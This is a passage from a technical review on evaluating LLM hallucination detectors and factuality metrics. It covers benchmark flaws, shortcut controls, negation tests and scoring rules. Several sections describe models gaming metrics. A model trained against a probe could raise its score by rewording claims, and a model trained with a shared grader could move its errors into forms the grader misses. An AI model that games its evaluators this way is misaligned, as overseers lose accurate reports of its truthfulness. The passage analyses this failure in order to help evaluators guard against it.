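OpenHalDet removes some of this confusion by providing a common benchmark, but its scoring method inflates some results. Li and colleagues used the full labelled test set to choose the direction of each detector's score, which a developer with unlabelled claims can't do. If high scores went with correct answers, they reversed the scale, which turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. As a result, none of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, and a useless detector looks better than chance on average.

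The effect is largest on small test sets. The set of programming problems from HumanEval has 33 items for Llama 3.2 3B, and the published AUROCs imply a split of 23 to 10. A random detector's AUROC then has a standard error of

√(34 / (12 × 23 × 10)) = 0.11

A detector that scores answers at random has an expected AUROC of about 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.11, or 0.59, if the researchers always choose the direction of its score that gives the higher AUROC. Several of the real detectors scored less than that. Even the best of them, in which the model judges its own answer, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.97. Janiak and colleagues' tables also contain no AUROC below 0.5, so they may have chosen directions in the same way, although they don't say so.

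An average over all the datasets can also mislead. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe SAPLMA scored 0.93 on tool use but 0.67 on news summaries. Li and colleagues trained a separate version of it on part of each dataset, so its scores are a poor guide to unfamiliar tasks. Perplexity and the other uncertainty scores were not trained on these datasets.

Running time varied even more than accuracy. On four datasets, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.77 and took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples. One version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with five others, reached 0.79 but took 444 seconds. Another detector that needs five extra answers had a reported time of only 5.1 seconds, which presumably leaves out the time needed to generate them.

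### What a report should state

A report on a detector should give readers enough information to work out how it would perform on their own claims:

- The base rate in the test, the base rate expected in use, and the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold.
- Precision at a recall fixed in advance, calculated for the expected base rate.
- The threshold, the direction of the score, and the data used to choose them, which should not be the test data.
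- The calibration error, if anyone will treat the score as a probability.
- The source of the labels, their agreement with people on a random sample, and the treatment of refusals.
- The model, the prompt, the typical length of its answers, and the number of answers sampled per question.
- The score of a detector that uses only answer length, and of one that flags everything.
- The number of hallucinations and correct claims in the test, with a confidence interval for each main result. For every AUROC above 0.85, *PARALLAX* (2026) also checks that shuffling the labels brings the score down to about 0.5, and reports the gap to a baseline that uses only the text.
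- Results for each kind of task, as well as the average.
- The time per claim, including any extra answers or searches.

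## Testing whether a detector relies on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as answer length, that predicts the labels in one dataset but has no bearing on truth. To check for one, a developer can build a second detector, called a control baseline, that receives only the suspected feature. The developer trains it on the same labels as the real detector and compares the two on the same test.

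If the control scores nearly as well as the detector, the detector's score is not good evidence that it recognises false claims. The detector may still be using real signs of error, the shortcut, or both. To find out which, the developer has to remove the shortcut from the data and test again.

### Answers that leak into the prompt

Many benchmarks pair each question with a right answer and a wrong one. If a test prompt contains both "Correct: 1903" and "Hallucination: 1905", a probe that reads the model's activations can get the label from those words, even if nothing in the activations would distinguish the model's own errors from its correct answers.

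*PARALLAX* tests for shortcuts using 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets, although it ran every method only on Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. A control compares the words of these two answers without using the model, giving more weight to rare words. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, is a linear classifier trained on how activations change between four of the model's upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since a model's own mistakes are often harder to spot than mistakes written deliberately. Whatever the cause, the HaluEval score is a poor guide to how well DRIFT works in ordinary use.

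A separate study, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), supports this conclusion. It tested a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned as a detector. The detector's F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had written the wrong answers on request. On natural errors, its F1 was 67% on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 66% on the study's own benchmark. HaluEval's larger share of hallucinations makes a high F1 easier to reach, but flagging every answer there would still give an F1 of only 67%.

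*PARALLAX* also checks detectors by shuffling the labels, but this can't reveal a leak. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to leaked text as well as to real signs of hallucination, so any detector would fall to about 0.50. One method's score on HaluEval fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.50 after shuffling, which doesn't rule out a leak.

### What survives of PARALLAX

The figures in *PARALLAX* contradict one another in several places:

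| Result | Main table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Text control on the two datasets without leaked answers | 0.77 on HaluBench, not run on RAGTruth | About 0.50 |
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Three label-free methods (MIND, HaloScope, SEPs) on HaluBench | 0.67 each | 0.62 at most |
| DRIFT on MedHallu, a medical dataset | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |

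The paper also describes HaluBench and RAGTruth as datasets in which the model answers freely. That is wrong for most of HaluBench, which Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled from six sources:

| Source | Items | Origin of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | A model wrote them on request |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o made small changes to right answers |
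| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made the errors while answering |

About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, the dataset whose results the researchers tell readers to disregard. Ravi and colleagues show the detector only one answer at a time, which removes the most obvious leak, but the wrong answers could still differ in style from the right ones.

RAGTruth's responses are natural, but none of the six older models that wrote them is among the 12 in *PARALLAX*, so every probe was applied to text that another model had written. This may not have mattered much, because Obeso and colleagues' probes did almost as well on other models' answers. But it means *PARALLAX* did not test whether a model's own errors on RAGTruth can be detected from its activations.

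The control is also flawed because it uses the reference answer. This is fair when the prompt contains that answer but gives the control an advantage when it doesn't. As printed, the control's formula also produces only one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the right and wrong answers get separate scores. The control's 0.77 on HaluBench is therefore hard to interpret.

The warning about HaluEval still holds, because both the drop to 0.62 and Chen and colleagues' results support it. There is also decent evidence that trained probes are better than label-free methods at recognising HaluBench's mostly artificial errors. DRIFT and SAPLMA, the early probe for truth, both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, while a method that compares repeated answers averaged 0.56. But the claim that no method beats chance on RAGTruth does not hold, because the paper's own table has a method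 at 0.78 and other researchers have trained probes that do clearly better than chance on the same dataset.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

A detector can also score well by recognising which questions a model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B's answer would be right, using the model's activations just before it answered.

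For the control, Seo and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the output of sBERT, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it stores few facts, and it has no access to Llama. A classifier trained on its output can learn that Llama is weak on a certain topic, but not whether Llama can answer a particular question. They call the control's score the Approximate Question-side Effect. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets, whereas a control with no shortcuts to exploit would score 0.50.

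They identify three main reasons why the question gives so much away:

- Llama's accuracy varies widely by subject, so the subject predicts the label.
- A question with two possible answers is easier to get right by guessing than an open one.
- Some datasets list only one of several right answers. If the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and the classifier learns to flag questions of that kind.

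The researchers then removed two-choice questions, kept the subjects in the training and test data separate, or did both, depending on the dataset. The table shows AUROCs before and after these changes.

| Dataset | Question alone | Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
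| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.07 |

(The paper lists two starting question-only scores for HotpotQA, 0.70 and 0.68, and uses the second to get a difference of 0.12. For Mintaka, it gives a starting difference of 0.09, which doesn't match the scores it lists.)

Seo and colleagues treat the difference as the part of the score that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They conclude that the classifier makes more use of this awareness once the shortcuts are gone. But AUROCs don't add up in this way, because a control at 0.83 leaves room for a difference of at most 0.17. If the two signals are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the relationship is

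z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

where z converts an AUROC into the matching point on the normal curve. For ParaRel before the changes, z is 1.21 for the activations and 0.94 for the question, which leaves 0.77 for the model's own signal. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78, far more than a difference of 0.06 suggests. After the changes, the same calculation gives 0.69. The implied signal also falls in the other three datasets, though only slightly in HotpotQA (from 0.75 to 0.73).

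The signals are unlikely to be fully independent, so these numbers are rough. They still suggest that the probes were detecting a real signal from the start, and that some of it didn't carry over to new subjects. The question-only control therefore shows that a published score is inflated, but subtracting the control's score understates the real signal.

Removing the shortcuts also changed which method looked best. One alternative to the probe tells Llama to answer in one word and reads the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, it scored 0.69 before the changes, while the probe scored 0.89. After them, it scored 0.73 and the probe scored 0.70. It also moved slightly ahead of the probe on Mintaka and HotpotQA, but not on Explain.

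A detector that only learns which questions are hard has some practical value. If users keep asking the same mix of questions, flagging every history question will catch some errors. But the detector gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, and it has to be retrained when the model improves at history.

### Negated and reworded claims

Rewording a claim is an easy test that needs no new facts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied it to SAPLMA by rebuilding the probe for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and then negating some of the test statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

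| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Accuracy on negated facts is below the 50% expected from guessing because the probes often gave a statement and its negation the same label. A probe that ignored the word "not" would always do this, so if it labeled about 82% of the originals correctly, it would label only about 18% of the negations correctly. The real probes' accuracy was only about a third of the way from 18% to 82%, so the negation affected their labels, but often not enough to change them.

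The last column is more worrying because the probe did only a little better than guessing on negated facts, even though its training data now included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the probe had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". More varied training data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because developers can only train on statements they can label, and those tend to be well known and easy to verify.

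Requiring a detector to be consistent doesn't stop it from relying on shortcuts. The researchers also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe without labels. It rewards the probe for giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one high and the other low. In the model's last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to those with one. These add up to almost exactly 1, but the probe was only 55% accurate because it had learned to recognise the word "not".

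*Truth is Universal*, a later paper that discusses this failure, reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Probes can therefore overcome the failure, but a developer can't assume that a given probe has done so.

A developer can pair each claim with its negation and count how often the detector gives the false one the higher score. A detector that responds only to the topic will be right about half the time, because both claims have the same topic. It is also useful to move the doubtful fact to the beginning of the sentence, particularly for detectors that give more weight to late tokens.

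### Data from a different source

A detector can pass these tests and still depend on some quirk of its training data that nobody has thought to check. Testing it on a dataset that other people built in a different way can expose this dependence even if nobody knows what the quirk is.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a leading result on RAGTruth relied on a shortcut. ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model draws on the source and on its own memory, had an overall AUROC of 0.73 on responses from Llama 2 7B. It did much worse within each kind of task, with an AUROC of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions of restaurants and other businesses.

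The overall score was higher because the tasks have very different error rates. The paper's results imply these counts in the test set:

| Task | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 |
| Questions | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |

The researchers built a control that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct responses (12%). For a detector that only says yes or no,

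AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

which comes to 0.71, almost the same as ReDeEP. The task is also easy to recognise, since the business records are in a structured data format. A linear probe on Llama's activations identified it perfectly.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, questions only | SQuAD |
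|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

None of the detectors did much better than guessing on SQuAD. Moving between tasks within RAGTruth also brought most scores close to 0.50. Even ReDeEP, which isn't trained on labels in the usual way, has settings that depend on the dataset. On Dolly, another set of document-based answers, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

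The researchers' conclusion that generalisation to new data is "currently out of reach" is too strong, because Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained mainly on long factual answers, also worked well on medical answers and mathematics. Those probes were trained on about ten times as many responses as RAGTruth's training set has from any one model (roughly 2,500). The errors also differed, since RAGTruth's labels mark whether a source supports what the response says, not whether it is true. A more cautious conclusion is that a probe trained on one small dataset probably won't generalise, but one trained on a larger dataset might.

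### Mentions mistaken for claims

A detector may also react to a word without checking whether the text asserts anything about the thing it names. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) studied this in vision-language models, which can describe images. In a caption, "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people but doesn't claim that there are any in the picture.

The researchers collected 25,497 mentions of objects from captions written by five models. GPT-4o sorted them into claims and mere mentions, and two people who checked 250 of its labels agreed with about 91% of them. There were four kinds of mere mentions: the purpose of something (as with the bench), pictures within the picture ("a painting of a ship"), denials ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control").

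With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 10% of correct claims, the 12 detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of mere mentions as hallucinations, depending on the detector and the model. Trained detectors averaged 56% and untrained ones 31%. One untrained detector, SVAR, flagged at least 97% of denials. It checks whether the model attends to the object in the image, and when a denial is correct, the image contains no such object.

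For one older model, LLaVA-1.5, adding mere mentions labelled as not hallucinated to the training data greatly improved a detector called Lookback Lens. With 20 examples, the share of mere mentions it flagged fell from 40% to 17%. With about 100, the share fell to 4%, and the detector still caught 52% of hallucinations, down from 54%.

The problem was harder to fix on the four newer models. Getting the rate down to between 5% and 10% took five to ten times as many examples, and the detectors then missed more hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, Lookback Lens went from catching 64% of hallucinations to 51%. This is probably because the newer models tend to phrase things differently when an object is absent, even if they only hedge. One probe flagged 73% to 83% of their hedges about absent objects, but 43% to 47% of those about objects that were there. Flagging "possibly a bird"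 when there is no bird is arguably useful, but even when Hsu and colleagues counted hedges as claims, trained detectors flagged 29% to 58% of the other mere mentions on the newer models.

Two of the study's controls are worth copying. One is a probe on a text-only language model, which reads the caption without the image. On captions from LLaVA-OneVision-2, it caught 68% of hallucinations, against 75% for a similar probe on the model that saw the image. The other control compares only mentions at similar positions in the caption, because hallucinations tend to come late. There, the AUROC of PAS, an untrained detector, fell to between 0.51 and 0.53, while a probe on the model's activations still scored 0.76 to 0.89.

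Hsu and colleagues tested only captions, but text-only detectors could easily have the same weakness. A detector that reacts to the pairing of Curie and 1905 would flag both "Curie did not win the physics prize in 1905" and "I said 1905 earlier, but that was wrong", even though both are true. Using that detector's score as the training reward would penalise a model for retracting an error.

### What a detection benchmark should contain

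Better test data would prevent some of these problems. Chen and colleagues propose seven properties that a benchmark should have:

- **Natural hallucinations**, which the model produced without anyone asking for them.
- **Test labels that people have verified.** When Chen and colleagues used a language model's labels instead, the F1 of one detector, itself a prompted language model, appeared to be 93%. With human labels, it was 69%.
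- **Long source documents.** The fine-tuned detector's F1 was 73% on sources under 1,000 characters and 50% on those over 5,000.
- **Training labels with realistic mistakes**, since developers rarely have perfect ones.
- **Both contradictions of the source and statements that it doesn't support.**
- **Responses from several models.**
- **Several subject areas.**

They found that none of 23 existing benchmarks has all seven, and built one that does, Trivia+. It has 3,224 responses from three models, and 35% of the responses contain a hallucination. The fine-tuned detector classified 72.7% of the responses in its test set correctly, compared with 65% for a detector that flagged nothing.

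The list is sensible, but it should also require that trivial detectors fail. RAGTruth has natural errors, human labels and responses from six models, yet a control that only identifies the task still scores 0.71 on it. Adding models or subjects can even create shortcuts, because if their error rates differ, a detector can improve its score by identifying the model or subject. Trivia+ combines questions from five datasets, so its users should run controls based only on the source dataset or only on the model, and report results within each group.

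### A detector at 0.93 and a control at 0.90

Suppose a developer has a probe with an AUROC of 0.93. A control trained on the same labels but given only the words of each claim scores 0.90. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.05, so the probe is probably slightly better than the control.

*PARALLAX* treats any lead of less than 0.05 over its control as a sign of a shortcut, so by that rule the developer would dismiss the result. That would be premature. By the formula for independent signals, a probe that added to the control's information could have a signal of its own worth 0.77. It is also possible that the probe has learned little more than the control. The two scores can't settle the matter, so the developer runs three more tests, with these invented results:

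| Test | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Hallucinations matched with correct claims that the control scores the same | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| New answers from the model in use, on new subjects | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Claims paired with their negations | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The matched test shows that the probe detects something beyond word choice. The new answers are closest to real use, so 0.72 is the most realistic figure for planning. The last row shows that the probe often fails to account for negation.

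The difference between an AUROC of 0.93 and one of 0.72 is large in practice. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claims are hallucinations and the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of correct claims, which is 95 claims. If the scores for correct and hallucinated claims follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 40 of the 50 hallucinations. At 0.72, the probe catches about 16, and roughly six out of seven flags are false alarms.

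The developer shouldn't use this probe to delete text or as a training reward. Deleting the claims it flags would remove far more true claims than false ones, and a model trained against the probe could raise its score just by rewording its claims. The probe could still help decide which claims a person checks first, since the claims it flags include about three times as many hallucinations as a random sample of the same size. Before using it for anything more, the developer should retrain it on matched claims and negations, then repeat the tests on claims not used in the first round.

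## Measuring whether the outputs became more truthful

To find out whether a detector and corrector make outputs more truthful, a developer has to compare the text that readers get with the system and without it. Even if the detector passes every test for shortcuts, the text may be no more truthful, because the corrector may damage what it edits or the model may learn to say less.

### Comparing answers with and without the system

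The developer needs a fixed set of prompts that weren't used to train the system or choose its thresholds, ideally a random sample of what users ask. The model answers each prompt twice, once alone and once with the detector and corrector running. Checkers who don't know which version they are reading then look up every claim in both, including those the detector accepted, so that the count includes errors the detector missed.

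For each version of the model, the developer counts the true claims, the false claims and the prompts that the model declined to answer. Usefulness has to be measured separately, for example by asking people which of the two versions' answers they prefer. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 50 answers are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated claims. Researchers often allow for this with a paired bootstrap, in which they draw a new set of prompts at random from the old one, with repeats, and recalculate the difference between the two versions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

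The hallucination rate alone can't replace these counts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and a developer tries two systems on it:

| | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| With system A | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| With system B | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Both systems halve the hallucination rate. System A removes 400 claims, at least 260 of them true, while system B replaces 100 false claims with true ones. System A still leaves fewer false claims, so the choice depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a true claim adds 1 point and a false one subtracts k points, A scores 540 − 60k and B scores 900 − 100k. A is better only if k is above 9, which may be reasonable for drug doses but not for a travel guide. If k is below about 1.9, A is worse than no system at all.

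Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran this kind of comparison on five methods of training a model to be more factual. They applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B and gave the trained and untrained models the same prompts. They checked the answers with VeriScore, using ten web search results per claim. The table shows averages per answer for 490 biography requests. The last column is a combined score for accuracy and detail, explained below.

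| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 15.6 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 0.34 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 0.34 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 18.5 | 0.28 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 15.3 | 0.34 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it hardly makes any claims. It was trained on the short answers of trivia datasets, so it often replied to a request for a biography with a few words. The combined score of FactGRPO, the reward that Chen and colleagues designed to protect detail, is the only meaningful gain that is statistically significant. The number of unsupported claims barely changed, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a fall of 51%. Amatya and colleagues did only a tenth of the published training, updated a small set of added weights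 instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once, so their result does not refute the earlier one. But a developer shouldn't expect the published gain from a scaled-down version of the method.

Usefulness can fall even when accuracy rises. Amatya and colleagues also repeated FLAME's original experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model and reproduced its gain in factual accuracy. But a judge preferred the FLAME-trained model's answers to those of a model with ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may explain part of the gap.

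### Measures that count what is missing

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues popularised it in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a biography into short facts and checks each against Wikipedia. The measure is easy to inflate, because an answer that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has a perfect score.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed how far this can go by training models to write biographies full of obvious statements. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 82.2% on FActScore after this training, while the much more capable Mistral 7B scored 54.0% when writing normally. Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim the weight

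w = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

where the obvious facts are statements such as "this person exists". A claim that follows almost certainly from them has a weight near 0, and one with a probability of 5% has a weight of 3.0. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another, so a paraphrase earns nothing extra. With the filter, GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%, and Mistral's only to 49.6%.

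Jiang and colleagues also replaced about half of the supported facts in some biographies with false ones and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never when Core was used. But Core still measures precision, so it would give systems A and B the same score if their claims were equally informative.

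To reward detail as well, Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K in 2024 along with the LongFact questions. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, then

precision = S / T

recall at K = min(1, S / K)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want, and facts beyond K earn no extra recall. Suppose the 1,000 claims in the example came from 50 similar answers, so that the original model makes 20 claims per answer, 16 of them true. System A leaves 10.8 true claims per answer and system B leaves 18.

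| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| With system A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| With system B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The systems are equally good for a reader who wants 10 facts, but system A is worse than the original model for one who wants 20. Developers should therefore choose K before they see any results. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims across the models they compare, but Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, which is much more than any of the five methods gained.

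F1@K is still in use in 2026, often with VeriScore as the checker. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose VeriScore because LongFact's original checker, SAFE, is more complex and expensive. Amatya and colleagues add a relevance filter because VeriScore counts true claims even if they are irrelevant to the prompt. The combined score in the biography table is F1@20 after this filter. For every model that wrote at length, roughly two fifths of the biographies contained irrelevant or repeated claims, and removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals.

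VeriScore's counts also vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted identical claims for fewer than half of the answers. Confirming a small difference between two systems therefore requires repeated scoring as well as a large set of prompts.

### Scores that reward guessing

A question with a single answer, such as the year of Curie's physics prize, needs a different measure. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this score helps hallucinations persist. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore favour models that guess.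 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, which is a slip.)

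Amatya and colleagues' results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions show how much the choice of score matters. They did not use a penalty or tell the models about one, so the scores in the last column were calculated afterwards with t = 0.75.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | −428 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | −319 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | −1,550 |
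| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | −2,804 |

FactGRPO had the highest accuracy, with 18 more right answers than the untrained model, but it also gave 380 more wrong ones. FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. Accuracy does not reflect this improvement, and Amatya and colleagues do not count it as a substantial gain. All four models scored below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question.

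In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025. Their simple method for reducing errors has the model answer twice and decline if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares below are calculated from the published scores on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
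|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model's output, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining, so that result doesn't show that declining no longer lowers accuracy. The experiment shows which version scores higher, but not whether developers would release more truthful models if benchmarks changed.

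Models don't always follow a stated target. Without the extra check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the penalty was stated in the question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that a model with poorly calibrated confidence isn't really applying the threshold, however often it declines. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is "80% sure" will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points on each such question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to train models to follow different targets, because training with a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold.

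Users also rarely state a target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests commercial products without telling them about its penalty of 4 points, which corresponds to a target of 0.8. This is closer to ordinary use, but it holds the products to a standard that their developers may not have chosen. Developers should test a system without a stated target to learn how it will behave for users, and with stated targets to learn whether its caution can be adjusted.

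Some prominent evaluations already penalize wrong answers. For example, the net score in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is equivalent to a target of 0.5. On this test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. The rate covers only questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Astra had fewer of these, so it must have given at least 44% fewer wrong answers. In contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. Judged by accuracy alone, both changes would have looked like improvements.

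### When the grader shares the system's blind spot

All these measures depend on someone or something labelling the claims correctly. If the same grader supplies the training labels and the final verdicts, training can move errors into a form that the grader misses. Suppose a grader catches every invented reference but never notices when a real reference fails to support the claim. Two trained models, C and D, each make 1,000 claims, as did the original:

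| | Invented references | Real but unsupportive references | Rate the grader reports | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 160 | 40 | 16% | 20% |
| Model C | 80 | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| Model D | 40 | 160 | 4% | 20% |

Model C halves both kinds of error. Model D makes as many errors as the original, but the grader measures a 75% drop and ranks it first. The evaluation of Goodfire's repair method has the same weakness in principle, although nothing suggests that errors shifted in this way.

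The easiest remedy is to plant known errors of each kind in correct text and count how many the grader finds. Nobody has to look up facts, and 100 planted errors of each kind would immediately expose the grader's blind spot in the example. But the test covers only the kinds of error the developer thinks of, and planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones.

A second grader can find problems that nobody anticipated, and a conclusion that holds under both graders is much safer than one that depends on a single grader. Regrading 500 long answers from each version costs about $700 at the $0.70 per answer that Obeso and colleagues paid. The second grader should come from another developer and, if possible, use different evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the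 methods changed. Replacing the judge on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed up to a third of the labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

The most convincing check is to have people look up the claims without seeing the detector's verdicts, but it also takes the most work. Two researchers on Amatya's team labelled 300 claims this way to test VeriScore. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. At those rates, the untrained model's biographies would contain about 17 supported claims each, not 12. VeriScore was therefore too strict in this sample, and there was little sign that it accepted false claims.

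Labelling a RAGTruth response costs an estimated $4.20. If checking a claim costs the same, checking 300 claims from each version would cost about $2,500 and would usually be enough to confirm a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. Confirming a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 claims from each version and cost about $56,000, even if the claims were independent. As models improve, human checks will become less practical for measuring small gains, but they can still be used to audit the grader. The sample should include plenty of claims that the grader accepted, because any false claims it consistently misses will be among them.

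### Invented references in published papers

References in published papers show how many hallucinations remain in text that people chose to release. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues looked up each title in an index of academic works, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match, and a search of Google Scholar resolved more. Some real references always fail such a search, so they estimated the share of hallucinated references by how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If 1.0% of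 references were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, for example, the estimate is 0.4%, but the method doesn't identify which references are hallucinated.

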